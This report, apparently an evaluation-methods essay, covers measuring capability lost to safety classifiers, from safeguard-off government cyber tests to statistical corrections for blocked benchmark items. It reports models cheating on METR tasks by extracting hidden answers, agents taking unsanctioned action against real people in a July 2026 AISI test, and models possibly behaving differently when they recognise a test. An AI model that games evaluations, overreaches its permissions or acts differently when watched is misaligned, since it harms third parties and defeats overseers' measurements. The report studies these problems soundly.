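When a helpful-only model still refuses some tasks, its score understates its underlying capability. Scores from an earlier snapshot are usually too low as well, because models tend to improve during training.

When a developer retrains a model to comply, the model may lose some accuracy as a side effect. It may also gain points for reasons unrelated to refusals, for example by giving a definite answer where the released model hedges. In that case, an evaluator would attribute too much of the gap between the two models' scores to refusals.

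Using a helpful-only model in place of the released one usually overstates the capability lost to the classifiers, because the estimate then includes the gain from removing the model's own refusals. The error is small where the model rarely refuses, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and could be large in biology. The released model with its classifiers off is the better choice for estimating this loss whenever the evaluator can get it.

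### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

Government testers often get versions of models with fewer safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do.

In December 2026, the institute published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models ran with their safeguards disabled. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short another. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

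GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 100% and is enough to show that it can usually do this task. The capability loss is unknown because the published results include no matching runs with the safeguards on. Those runs would probably have scored close to zero, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took more than 15 hours, giving a classifier many chances to fire. As on ExploitBench, almost none of that loss would come from false positives by the policy standard.

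Coverage of the test doesn't specify whether OpenAI also removed the models' own refusals. This hardly matters for the two Astra models, because refusals can't have lowered a perfect score. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the score alone can't rule out refusals as a cause of its failures, but a lack of skill is likelier, since testers who read the transcripts would have noticed widespread refusals.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute considers the results a minimum for what the models can do. Better tools or a larger budget could raise performance. But no human defenders were watching, and a set-up error gave the models more access to the network than the institute had intended, so the results may overstate how well the models would have done on the network as designed.

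Testing without safeguards also has risks. During a July 2026 cybersecurity test that gave agents access to the open internet, AISI found that some had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The models involved included Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop. The December tests had no internet access, which makes them safer but excludes any task that needs live websites.

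### METR's access

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work by themselves, had access to both a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and the final one. METR (2026) doesn't give separate scores for the two versions, so its results can't be used to work out how much the safeguards lowered performance. The results do show that a score can remain uncertain even without safeguards.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden information about the answers. METR had to decide how to score those attempts, as an evaluator must with blocked items, and the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on that decision.

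| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, just as excluding blocked items can remove most of a benchmark.

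METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions based on private information. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Which models evaluators can test also depends on companies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them done in partnership with developers. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies provide access to their models and free use of them.

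The models with published unfiltered results are not a random sample. If companies grant access mostly when they expect reassuring results, the published evaluations will make models look safer than they are. Companies could instead grant access first for the models that worry them most, and METR's list doesn't show which happens more often.

According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier external evaluations. The project studied the risks of AI agents inside the companies, so it doesn't provide classifier comparisons either.

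### Trusted-access programs

Companies also lift some safeguards for customers they have vetted. Anthropic offers selected biologists access to Mythos 5's biology abilities for specific beneficial uses. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI planned to give qualifying organizations versions with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

An evaluator who qualifies for an exemption from the safety classifiers can run the same items through an exempt account and an ordinary one. Some of the subject's classifiers may stay on in a weaker form for the exempt account, so the difference in scores is best treated as a minimum for the loss in that subject. This loss includes the effect of correct blocks as well as false positives.

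These programs are better suited to using a model than to measuring it. Companies choose participants based on their work, such as defending important software, and the programs' terms may not cover running benchmarks. Results from participants' own projects are also a poor sample, because participants bring the tasks that the exemption is meant to help with. For example, the false-positive rate could be far higher among vetted vaccine researchers than among students.

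Even the ordinary account may not represent all customers. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary to accounts it judges to be higher risk, and its Astra model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from those accounts. An evaluator who sends hundreds of questions about attacks could look like a high-risk user. If OpenAI applied the stricter boundary to the evaluator's ordinary account, the gap between the two accounts would be larger than the loss for a typical customer.

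### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to giving their own evaluation teams and independent outside teams adequate access to a model. Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists".

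The Code also calls for enough time and engineering support, and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The support should include checking results for software bugs and model refusals that could make capability look too low. This is, in effect, the kind of record-reading that finds uncounted blocks.

After release, signatories are to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and the matching version with the fewest mitigations. An evaluator with both could run the paired comparison that outsiders could not run on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the version with the fewest mitigations is helpful-only, though, the gap between the two would include the effect of model refusals, and the evaluator would also need a version with the classifiers off to separate that effect from the effect of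 the classifiers.

Several conditions weaken these provisions. Words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave room for argument, and a company that has no helpful-only model doesn't have to make one. Signatories can skip outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they look for qualified evaluators and find none. The access is for studying systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a teacher whose genetics questions get blocked, or an evaluator studying that problem, has no obvious claim to it.

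Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from August 2, 2026, including by requesting access to models. The Commission could then check a company's figures itself, even if no outside evaluator had the access to do so.

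### Security and verification

Companies have good reasons to limit access to these versions. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could use the model for the attacks the safeguards are meant to prevent. Sending the weights to an evaluator's own computers would give thieves another place to copy them from. RUSI (2026), a British defense and security think tank, worked with 39 experts on a matrix of the risks of different types of access and ways to reduce them.

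Evaluators can lower the risk of misuse with ordinary security measures. In its account of how it handles confidential information, METR (2026) says it puts login keys for models without production safeguards in a more sensitive category than keys for public models, and lets only the researchers working on a model's evaluation generate or see that model's answers. But the July incident shows that the models themselves can cause harm even when the people testing them have no bad intentions.

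Evaluators with private test questions also take a risk, because a benchmark becomes useless if a company stores its questions and later trains on them. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to test Fable 5 for this reason. The Code bars signatories from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without permission. This rule may conflict with security, because a company that has no record of how an evaluator used an unsafeguarded model can't check for misuse afterwards.

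The evaluators reply that without access, the public has to take the company's word. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so OpenAI's statement that it had fixed a problem went unverified. Outsiders may therefore have neither a working version with safeguards nor one without, and measuring the capability loss requires both.

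Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators should also be able to examine a model's internal activity. A model may recognize a test and behave differently without mentioning the test in its reasoning. If so, even a score measured with classifiers off could be wrong, and reading the answers would not reveal the error. This matters most for tests of whether a model would deceive people, and less for measuring how many exam questions a classifier wrongly blocked.

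The security argument is also much weaker for those exam questions. An unfiltered answer to a question about cell division gives an attacker nothing that isn't in a textbook. A developer could turn the classifiers off for a fixed list of harmless items and keep them on for everything else, or it could run those items without the classifiers and publish the result for each one. Unfiltered results for even a small random sample of the blocked items would help, since evaluators can use them to correct a large filtered run. But the developer would have to see the items first, so this would work for public benchmarks like GPQA Diamond but not for private ones.

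## Estimating the missing scores from other items and other models

Most outside evaluators never get a version of the model without classifiers. But they have its answers to the items that weren't blocked, and often other models' answers to every item, and they can use these to estimate how the model would have done on the blocked items. Statisticians have worked on such missing-data problems for decades, because people skip survey questions and patients drop out of drug trials. Their methods are easy to apply to blocked items, but each depends on an assumption about why the answers are missing, and a classifier that blocks by topic violates the simplest of these assumptions.

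### Why the answers are missing

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes missing data. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data, which *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* traces to that paper.

Data are missing completely at random when every case has the same chance of going missing. Blocks would fit this description if they acted like a faulty server that randomly dropped one request in ten, whatever the question. The answered items would then be a random sample of the benchmark, and leaving out the others would not bias the score.

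Data are "missing at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends only on features the analyst has recorded. Suppose a classifier let all physics questions through and blocked each biology question with 50% probability. The answered biology questions would still be a representative sample of all the biology questions, so an evaluator who knew each question's subject could correct for biology being underrepresented.

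Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even after the analyst has accounted for every recorded feature. A classifier can't detect whether the model would have been right, but it may react to something that also affects the answer, such as difficulty. Hard technical questions tend to look more dangerous, so the classifier may block more of the questions the model would have got wrong. A classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it could have the opposite effect, by stopping correct, detailed answers and passing vague, wrong ones.

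When blocks depend on topic, the scores they remove aren't missing completely at random. LatchBio says that Fable 5.1's refusals were "not random", and its results suggest that subject alone doesn't explain them. Fable 5.1 refused some genomics tasks that called for interpretation, but not simpler ones such as counting the single-letter differences between a genome and a reference. The genomics tasks that weren't blocked were therefore probably easier than the blocked ones, so correcting for subject alone would leave the score too high.

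Leaving out the missing cases gives an unbiased answer only if they are missing completely at random, according to *Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of the Causal Effect Under Outcome-Independent MNAR Confounding* (2024). Multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, also works for data missing at random. Neither method is reliable for data missing not at random. The run alone can't show which case applies, because checking would require the missing answers.

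### An example with 50 blocked items

Take an invented benchmark of 200 items with one trial each.

| Subject | Items | Blocked | Answered | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 120 | 0 | 120 | 108 (90%) |
| Biology | 80 | 50 | 30 | 21 (70%) |

Leaving out the blocked items gives 129 right out of 150, or 86.0%. That is too high if biology is harder for this model, because biology makes up 40% of the benchmark but only 20% of the answered items. Weighting each subject by its share of the benchmark lowers the score to 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82.0%.

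The 82.0% estimate is correct only if the model would also have got 70% of the blocked biology items right. If it would have got 60% of them right (30 of the 50), the unfiltered score is 159 out of 200, or 79.5%. Leaving out the blocked items then overstates the score by 6.5 points, and weighting by subject overstates it by 2.5 points.

Only the accuracy on the blocked items, $\bar u_B$, is unknown, and the score depends on it in a simple way:

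$$U=\frac{129+50\,\bar u_B}{200}=0.645+0.25\,\bar u_B$$

Each 10-point error in the estimated score on the blocked items therefore moves the overall score by 2.5 points. Trying a range of values for the unknown score is called a sensitivity analysis.

| Assumed accuracy on blocked items | Score | Note |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.5% | Lowest possible |
| 50% | 77.0% | |
| 60% | 79.5% | The truth in this example |
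| 70% | 82.0% | Same as on answered biology |
| 86% | 86.0% | Blocked items left out |
| 100% | 89.5% | Highest possible |

The table makes it easier to judge each scoring rule. Reporting 86.0% implies that the model would have scored 16 points higher on the blocked biology questions than on the ones it answered, which is hard to believe. The table also helps with rankings. If a rival model scored 80.0%, the tested model would be ahead only if it would have got more than 62% of the blocked items right, and readers can judge how likely that is.

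The first and last rows are the no-assumption bounds, which are 25 points apart. An evaluator can narrow this range by assuming a limit on how strongly blocking depends on the hidden result. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) does this by limiting how much knowing the outcome could change the log-odds that a case is observed.

A simplified version works for the example. Suppose the odds of getting past the classifier differ by at most a factor of two between the biology items the model would get right and those it would get wrong. The odds of a right answer on the blocked items must then be within a factor of two of the odds on the answered ones, which are 70 to 30. Accuracy on the blocked items is therefore between 54% and 82%, and the score is between 78.0% and 85.1%. The true factor in the example is 1.56, so the range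 includes the true score. But the evaluator has to choose the factor and can't tell from the data whether two is too large or too small.

The National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) stresses that conclusions from incomplete data rely on "subjective, untestable assumptions" about the missing values, and that people who use common methods don't always know which assumptions they are making.

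A sensitivity analysis takes a few minutes and requires only the counts of right, wrong and blocked items. Fallback models helped Fable 5.1 with 195 of the 262 tasks in Vals AI's SRE Bench, so a 10-point error in the estimated score on those tasks moves the overall score by 7.4 points.

### Weighting the answered items

Weighting by subject is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting, which counts each answered item more heavily the less likely such items were to get through. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the model answered item $i$ and 0 if a classifier blocked it. Let $Y_i$ be the item's unfiltered mark and $\hat\pi_i$ the estimated chance that an item like it gets through. The weighted score is

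$$\hat U_W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{R_iY_i}{\hat\pi_i}$$

In the example, $\hat\pi$ is 1 for physics and 30/80, or 0.375, for biology. Each answered biology item therefore counts as about 2.67 items (1/0.375). The 21 right biology answers count as 56, and the score is (108 + 56)/200, or 82.0% again.

The formula is more useful when the evaluator knows more about each item than its subject. A regression can estimate $\hat\pi_i$ from features such as the topic within biology, the length of the question and the file types in a task. LatchBio's results suggest that it would also be worth recording whether a task calls for interpretation. If the classifier blocks only some of an item's trials, the scores from the unblocked trials can stand in for the missing ones, although the unblocked trials may not be typical.

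*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions for this kind of correction. The recorded features must fully explain which answers are missing, and every kind of item must have some chance of not being blocked.

The estimate is also unreliable when items have a close to zero chance of getting past the classifier. If the classifier had blocked 78 of the 80 biology items, the remaining two would stand for 40 items each, and changing one answer from wrong to right would raise the score by 20 points. Even in the original example, with 30 biology answers, the 82.0% has a margin of about ±5 points. This margin covers only random variation in which biology items got through, not any error in the assumption.

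### Predicting from other models' results

Other models' results can show whether the blocked items are harder than the ones the evaluated model answered. Evaluators can run an open-weight model on their own machines with no safety classifier, so it can answer every item. If this reference model gets 20 of the 30 answered biology items right (67%) and 30 of the 50 blocked ones (60%), that would suggest the blocked items are somewhat harder.

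| Biology items | Answered by the tested model | Tested model right | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 20 | 18 (90%) | 30 |
| Reference model wrong | 10 | 3 (30%) | 20 |

If the same percentages hold on the blocked items, the tested model would have got 30 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3 = 33 of them right, or 66%. Let $\hat y_i$ be the predicted mark on item $i$, $A$ the answered items and $B$ the blocked ones. Filling in the predictions gives

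$$\hat U_P=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i\in A}Y_i+\sum_{i\in B}\hat y_i\right)=\frac{129+33}{200}=81.0\%$$

This estimate is one point closer to the true 79.5% than weighting by subject, because it accounts for the reference model's lower score on the blocked items. It assumes that, among biology items with the same reference-model result, whether the classifier blocks an item is unrelated to the tested model's result. In the example that isn't quite true, so the estimate is still 1.5 points too high.

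With many reference models, an evaluator can put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, and estimate the empty cells from patterns in the filled ones. This method, called matrix completion, works poorly when the tested model is better than all the reference models, as a new frontier model normally is.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, used 19 benchmarks to compare 11 methods of estimating a model's full score from 50 items. The table gives the average error in points for three of the methods.

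| Method | Models similar to the reference models | Models better than the reference models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Matrix completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Predictions plus a correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Matrix completion beat the plain average when the reference models and the tested models were similar. When the reference models came from the bottom half of the ranking and the tested models from the top 30%, its error was three times the plain average's. An evaluator who filled in Fable 5's blocked answers from weaker models could easily make an error larger than the capability loss being measured. Zhang and colleagues also chose the 50 items at random, but the items a classifier blocks are not a random sample.

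A related method predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark rather than on individual items. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, filling 23.3% of the table. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation. When they hid known scores, their program, BenchPress, predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. The median error was 4.8 points for newly released models with five known scores each.

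BenchPress could estimate a model's score on a benchmark where the classifiers blocked every item, as long as the model had scores on other benchmarks. But its error of almost 5 points is as large as the largest difference Anthropic has published between scores with and without classifiers. The public scores also come from different test set-ups, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the harness alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. They also warn that the missing scores in their table aren't random, because popular models and benchmarks have far more scores. If classifiers blocked items in the runs that produced some of the known scores, the prediction would reflect part of the loss.

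### Combining weights and predictions

The correction in the last row of Zhang and colleagues' comparison is called augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. It belongs to a family of methods that statisticians call doubly robust. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues give the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\hat U_{DR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat y_i+\frac{R_i\,(Y_i-\hat y_i)}{\hat\pi_i}\right]$$

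The evaluator predicts the model's score on every item, including those the model answered. The evaluator can measure the prediction errors on the answered items, so they weight those errors to represent the blocked items as well and add the weighted errors to the predictions. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the predictions or the weights are right.

Suppose the evaluator uses a poor prediction for biology, putting every item at 50%, which predicts 40 right out of 80. On the 30 answered items it predicts 15 right, but the model got 21, an error of 6. Dividing 6 by 0.375 gives 16, so the corrected biology total is 40 + 16 = 56 and the score is 82.0%. The weighting fully corrects the error from the poor prediction.

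Now suppose the evaluator predicts from the reference model's results but wrongly believes that half the biology items got through. Those predictions add up to 21 on the answered items, the same as the model's actual total, so there is no error for the wrong weights to multiply and the score stays at 81.0%.

Neither result equals the true 79.5%. Double robustness protects against a bad prediction or a bad weight, but the prediction and the weight both rely on recorded features. If the classifier tends to block items that are harder in some way the evaluator hasn't recorded, both are wrong in the same direction. The good results that Zhang and colleagues got with AIPW don't address this problem, because they drew the items at random and so knew every item's chance of selection. Even then, in the harder setting, AIPW's error was only about 13% lower than the plain average's with 50 items and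 about 2% lower with 200.

### Models of skipped exam questions

Exam designers have a similar problem when students leave questions blank. Their usual tool is item response theory, which gives each test-taker an ability and each question its own difficulty. In the version that Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, apply to AI models, the chance that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

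$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_j\theta_i+b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the tested model's ability, $b_j$ is how easy the item is, and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. An evaluator can estimate $a_j$ and $b_j$ from other models' answers and $\theta_i$ from the tested model's own answers, then use the formula to predict the tested model's scores on the blocked items.

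A rough version of this for the example assumes that all answered biology items are equally hard, that all blocked ones are equally hard, and that every $a_j$ has the same value. The reference model's odds of a right answer are 2 to 1 on the answered items and 1.5 to 1 on the blocked ones, which is a quarter lower. Reducing the tested model's odds of 70 to 30 by a quarter gives 1.75 to 1, or 64%. The estimated score is then 80.4%.

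Ordinary item response models still assume that which answers are missing doesn't matter once ability and difficulty are known. Some researchers relax this assumption by giving each test-taker a second trait, the tendency to leave questions blank, which can correlate with ability. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) presents a model of this kind that also treats skipped questions differently from those the student never reached. In simulations, the model recovered the true values better than dropping the incomplete records did. Guo and Xu also applied it to PISA, the international school test.

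Whether missing answers matter can vary within one exam. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) analyzed a test of mathematics, logic and verbal comprehension. For a group of items, mostly in mathematics, students' chance of answering depended significantly on their ability, so it was reasonable to count a blank against them. The link was weak in logic and verbal comprehension. Ignoring the blanks changed the main conclusions about how to group the students.

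These statistical models fit blocked items less well than they fit blank answers. A student often skips a question because they don't know the answer, but a block mainly reflects the question and the company's policy. The correlation with ability might even have the opposite sign, since companies have reasons to put the strictest classifiers on their most capable models. Estimating it would also take many AI models with different block patterns, and models from one company may share similar classifiers. The item difficulties are probably more useful here than the extra trait.

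Qu and colleagues tested their method on artificial data for all three of Rubin's cases. For data missing not at random, they hid every wrong answer to some items, which they say mimics items that trigger safety mechanisms, among other failures. Their method still ranked the models accurately. However, a real safety classifier also hides right answers, and those cause the capability loss when blocks count as wrong.

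### When the classifier blocks a whole subject

Weighting fails if the classifier blocks all 80 biology items, because the formula then divides by a zero chance of getting through and there are no biology answers to weight up. In the MMLU probe, for example, Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions. A doubly robust estimate has the same problem, because it needs answered biology items to measure and correct the errors in its biology predictions.

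Software can hide this failure. A regression that estimates the chance of getting through from several features may return 0.5% for a kind of item that never gets through, and the program will report a score without a warning. Counting the answered items for each subject and type of task before any weighting would reveal the gap.

A few answers provide little more information than none. On TxBench-PP, each of the 7 tasks that Fable 5.1 answered would have to represent about 14 tasks. If, hypothetically, 4 of the 7 answers were right, the 95% interval for the pass rate on tasks like those seven would run from 18% to 90%. The seven may also not be representative of the whole benchmark.

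In these cases, the evaluator can still estimate the missing scores from other models' results, but has to assume that the tested model's strengths in physics carry over to biology as other models' do. The evaluator can't test this assumption with answers from the run.

### Getting answers for a random sample of blocked items

Survey researchers solve a version of this problem with double sampling. When people don't return a questionnaire, the researchers pick a random sample of the nonrespondents and try much harder to reach that sample. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) traces the method to Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz in 1946.

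*A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two US states that received roughly 53,000 replies, but at response rates of only 27% and 39%. The researchers drew a second random sample of 1,300 people who hadn't replied, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from over 90%. Those answers reduced the bias more than thousands more volunteers would have.

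For a benchmark, the evaluator draws a random sample of the blocked items and gets unfiltered answers to those alone. The developer could run them with the classifiers off, or the evaluator could use an exempt account. The evaluator should draw the sample, since a developer who chose the items could pick easy ones. If $k$ items are blocked and the model gets a share $\bar y_S$ of the $m$ sampled ones right, then

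$$\hat U=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i\in A}Y_i+k\,\bar y_S\right),\qquad SE=\frac{k}{n}\sqrt{\left(1-\frac{m}{k}\right)\frac{\bar y_S(1-\bar y_S)}{m}}$$

The evaluator scored 20 of the 50 blocked items and 12 were right, which gives an estimate of 79.5% with a standard error of 2.1 points. The margin is about ±4 points, whereas the possible scores previously spanned 25 points. The estimate needs no assumption about the classifier, because the evaluator chose the items at random. Reducing the margin to ±2 points would require scoring about 37 of the 50.

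Double sampling also works when the classifier blocks a whole subject. If it blocked all 80 biology items, a random sample of 20 would give a margin of about ±7 points. On SRE Bench, a sample of 20 would have to represent 195 tasks and would give a margin of about ±15 points, so the evaluator would need a much larger sample.

The second sample can also have missing scores. If 2 of the 20 items are still blocked on an exempt account, the answer again depends on a guess about those two. The possible range is then a tolerable 2.5 points wide, before adding the sampling margin.

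### Adding predictions to the sample

An evaluator who already has predictions can use them to get more out of the sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine a small set of real measurements with many machine predictions and still get valid margins of error, however bad the predictions are. Applied to blocked items, the estimate is

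$$\hat U=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i\in A}Y_i+\sum_{i\in B}\hat y_i+\frac{k}{m}\sum_{i\in S}(Y_i-\hat y_i)\right]$$

where $S$ is the sample. This resembles the doubly robust formula, but the evaluator now knows each blocked item's chance of selection instead of having to guess it.

In the example, the model's predicted score on all 50 blocked items is 66%. Suppose the random 20 happen to be slightly easy, with an average predicted score of 69%, and the model gets 13 right, or 65%. The predictions were 4 points too high on the sample, so we lower the 66% to 62%, which gives an estimated overall score of 80.0%. The sample alone would have given 80.8%, which is further from the true 79.5% because it isn't adjusted for the sampled items being easy.

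The margin shrinks more when the predictions are better. If the model would really get 24 of the 30 blocked items that the reference model got right, and 6 of the other 20, the margin falls from ±4.2 points to about ±3.6. If the predictions were useless, subtracting them would only add noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes the usual protection, which is to multiply every prediction by a tuning weight. A weight of zero gives the plain sample estimate, and a well-chosen weight never makes the margin wider than that estimate's.

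Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a method of this kind on real benchmarks in *CollabEval* (2026), to save money rather than to deal with blocks. They ran models on a random part of each benchmark, predicted the rest by matrix completion and corrected the predictions with the real answers. On five benchmarks, including MMLU and SWE-bench, this narrowed the margins of error by over 20% on average when the random part was small. Without the correction, the margins of error missed the true score too often.

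Fisch and colleagues' guarantee requires that the items to run be chosen independently of the items themselves. An evaluator therefore can't treat the 30 biology items that passed the classifier as the random sample.

Items can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the evaluator knows those chances. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) shows that in an idealized setting, the best policy samples each item in proportion to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's chance of answering it correctly. This samples items with uncertain results more often. To keep the estimate unbiased, the formula divides each prediction error by the item's chance of selection. In the example, items with a predicted 30% chance of a correct answer would be sampled about 1.5 times as often as those with a predicted 90% chance.

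Wu and colleagues report that their full method matched the precision of uniform sampling with as little as a fifth of the questions. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that no selection rule was best on every dataset and that uniform sampling was competitive. For 50 blocked items, uniform sampling seems good enough and is much easier to explain to a developer.

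### Testing a method by hiding known answers

Evaluators who can't get unfiltered answers from the model they are evaluating can at least test their estimation method on another model whose full results they have. They hide that second model's answers to the items the classifier blocked for the first, estimate the second model's full score from its remaining answers, and compare the estimate with its actual score.

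Suppose the reference model in the example also got 102 of the 120 physics items right. Its full score is then 152 out of 200, or 76.0%.

| Method, with the 50 items hidden | Estimate for the reference model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden items left out | 81.3% | 5.3 points too high |
| Weighted by subject | 77.7% | 1.7 points too high |

Weighting by subject therefore removes most, but not all, of the error for the reference model. Subtracting the same 1.7 points from the tested model's 82.0% gives 80.3%, which is closer to the true 79.5%. Repeating the test with a dozen models would show how much the error varies between them, and so how far to trust the adjustment.

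The hidden items must follow the real pattern of the classifier's blocks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page reports a more common kind of check, in which results are hidden at random. The lab set aside a random fifth of 81 AI models' results on 450 prompts and fitted a simple item response model to the rest. The fitted model distinguished right answers from wrong ones well in the hidden results, with an AUC of 0.899 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But with random gaps, nearly every prompt still has results from most models, and every model has results on most prompts. The check therefore gives little evidence of how well the method would work when one model has no results on a whole topic.

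Zeng, Arbour and colleagues took human ratings of almost 82,000 chat messages, hid some with a formula based on recorded features, and compared three estimates with the true averages. Leaving out the hidden ratings gave biased averages, with margins of error that didn't include the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For ratings of humor, the margin included the true average only when it accounted for similarity between messages in the same conversation. The same precaution makes sense for benchmark questions about the same passage or data file. Because the recorded features determined which ratings were hidden, the data were missing at random by design, so the test couldn't show how the estimates perform when data aren't missing at random.

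The best models for this test are close in ability to the one with missing scores, because the blocked items might be much harder than the rest for a weak model while all the items are easy for a strong one. For Fable 5 the ideal choice is Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Anthropic could hide Mythos 5's scores on the items where Fable 5 was blocked, and report how far each method's estimate was from the actual result. That would help outsiders on later benchmarks for which Anthropic publishes no unfiltered score.

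### Published uses

Few published AI evaluations use these methods for answers that the evaluator wanted but didn't get, and none appears to have used them to estimate how much capability a real model loses to a safety classifier's blocks. The work by Fisch, Wu, Zhang and their colleagues concerns items that evaluators chose not to run.

The closest example is *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models assess their own limits. In one of its experiments, about 28% of results were missing because of API failures, and statistical checks showed that the gaps weren't completely random. *MIRROR* therefore calculated its main result, the percentage fall in a failure rate between two conditions, in four ways.

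| Treatment of missing results | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|
| Left out | 72.9% |
| Counted as wrong | 55.5% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 72.9% |
| Range if missing not at random, under a moderate limit | 12.3% to 77.8% |

Weighting by the recorded features changed the result by only 0.03 points, but unrecorded features could still matter. The range in the last row is a better guide to the uncertainty, and it is so wide that the estimated size of the effect depends mostly on assumptions about the missing results.

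Other evaluations use simpler checks. *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages sway a model's judgments, couldn't read a yes or no in 7% of 84,088 responses. It replaced the unreadable ones with the values that would push the result furthest in one direction, then in the other. The effect kept its sign both times, but its exact size remained uncertain. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, leaves out refusals, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the most common answer to the same item. This is a weaker check because it assumes that the refused answers would have been like the others, which is the assumption in doubt.
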